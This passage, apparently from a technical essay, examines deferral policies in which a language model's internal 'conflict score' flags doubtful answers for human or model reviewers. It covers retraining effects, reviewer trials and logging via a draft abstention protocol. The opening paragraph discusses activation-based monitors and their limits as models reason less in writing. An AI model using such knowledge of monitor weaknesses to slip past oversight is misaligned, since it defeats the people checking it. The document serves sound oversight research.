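This kind of check may become less useful as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. These monitors mainly detect misbehaviour, not competing answers. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A conflict score would need other safeguards alongside it, such as requiring human approval for every irreversible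 action.

More training may not remove the confident errors either. Mendi and Bent point out a limitation of GRPO, which scores each response against the average of its group. If all eight responses to a question make the same wrong choice, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### The score after training

Training can change which errors a model makes and what its internal states mean, so the developer has to collect and grade new answers after training. They then compare how well the old score predicts errors before and after training, among answers with similar output confidence. If its AUROC falls, they refit the score on the trained model. If refitting restores the AUROC, the internal states still contain the information and only the readout is out of date. The policy fails if the new score is also weak.

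AUROC can fall after training because training damaged the signal or because it corrected the errors that were easiest to detect. Looking separately at questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that refitted probes still worked after accuracy training, and the probes of Prasad and colleagues kept working through 360 training steps. Neither group tested a conflict score.

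The developer should also check whether training has made deferral better or only more frequent. After Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct decisions, it missed 40% of the moments when it should have spoken, down from 58%. But it also spoke at 33% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23%. Its AUROC hardly changed, from 0.637 to 0.640, so it spoke more often without getting better at choosing when. Repeated runs of the same training also differed more than the two reward schemes did, so a single run can't show whether a method preserves a score or destroys it.

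### A trial with reviewers

A good signal will not help if the person or system that receives the deferred cases does worse on them than the model would. Bailo found this with doomGemma, a model trained for Doom that was right 86% of the time. Deferring its least confident 30% of decisions to Qwen3.6, which was right only 69% of the time, lowered accuracy to 84%, and no deferral rate did better than doomGemma alone.

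A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still help. Gemma 4 was right on 50% of decisions, compared with 56% for the base version of Laya. But when Bailo passed Gemma the 30% of decisions in which Laya was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 67%. The whole 11-point gain came from those decisions, so Gemma's accuracy on them must have been about 37 points higher than Laya's. A trial therefore has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the policy defers.

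These reviewers were models, but people also respond to how a system presents a case. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments that found this. In one, by Bondi and colleagues, people did better when they were told that the system had deferred a case but were not shown its prediction. In another, changing the displayed confidence changed people's judgements.

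The effect could cancel much of the benefit of a good conflict score. In the earlier example, the score flagged 300 answers, half of them wrong. A reviewer who errs on 5% of the 300 leaves 15 errors. A reviewer who sees the model's answers and accepts 30% of the wrong ones leaves 45, even without overturning any right answers. Naming both candidates in the request might avoid this by showing that the question is unsettled, or it might distract the reviewer from a correct third answer.

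A developer could test how the presentation of deferred cases affects reviewers by assigning the cases at random to different formats. Some reviewers would see only the question, others the question with both candidate answers in random order, and others the question with the model's answer and its confidence. The developer would record the time each case took, and would measure reviewers' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Including a random sample of cases that the policy did not defer would stop reviewers from assuming that every answer they see is doubtful, and would also let the developer find confident errors.

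Time matters because reviewers can handle only so many cases. At two minutes each, 300 cases take ten hours. If reviewers are so busy that the penalty for each review doubles and nothing else changes, the threshold for deferring rises from 15% to 25%. Gao, Pang and colleagues designed their method to handle such changes without retraining. It learns from past cases how people respond to different presentations, then uses the current penalty to choose when to defer and what to show.

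A late answer may also be of little use. When Bailo tested deferral in live play, the reasoning model typically took 9 to 29 seconds per decision while the game went on. A control version told the character to explore whenever the system would have deferred, and it covered as much of the map as the version that used the reasoning model's plans. The character died about twice as often under the control, but with three games per version this could be chance. A trial with people needs a similar control, such as automatically asking the user for more detail, to show whether the reviewers' judgement adds anything.

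After the trial, the system needs a record of what happened to each case. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a format for this record in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. An agent that should not decide a case declares an abstention and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. The system logs the abstention and routes the case to a suitable person or group. Without this log entry, an operator might not know whether the agent abstained, crashed or timed out.

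CHAP also records how and why reviewers change an agent's work, and can mark whether a reviewer kept the agent's decision or replaced it. Replacements are more useful labels for testing a conflict score, since a reviewer may edit a correct answer only to improve its tone. The confidence in these records is the model's self-reported, uncalibrated number, so a developer would also need to log the conflict score and the estimated chance of error. CHAP is still a draft, and Shahid and colleagues say it needs pilots and comparative studies. But its "shadow" mode, which records an agent's output without delivering it, would let a developer run several of these tests on real requests before any user depends on the policy.
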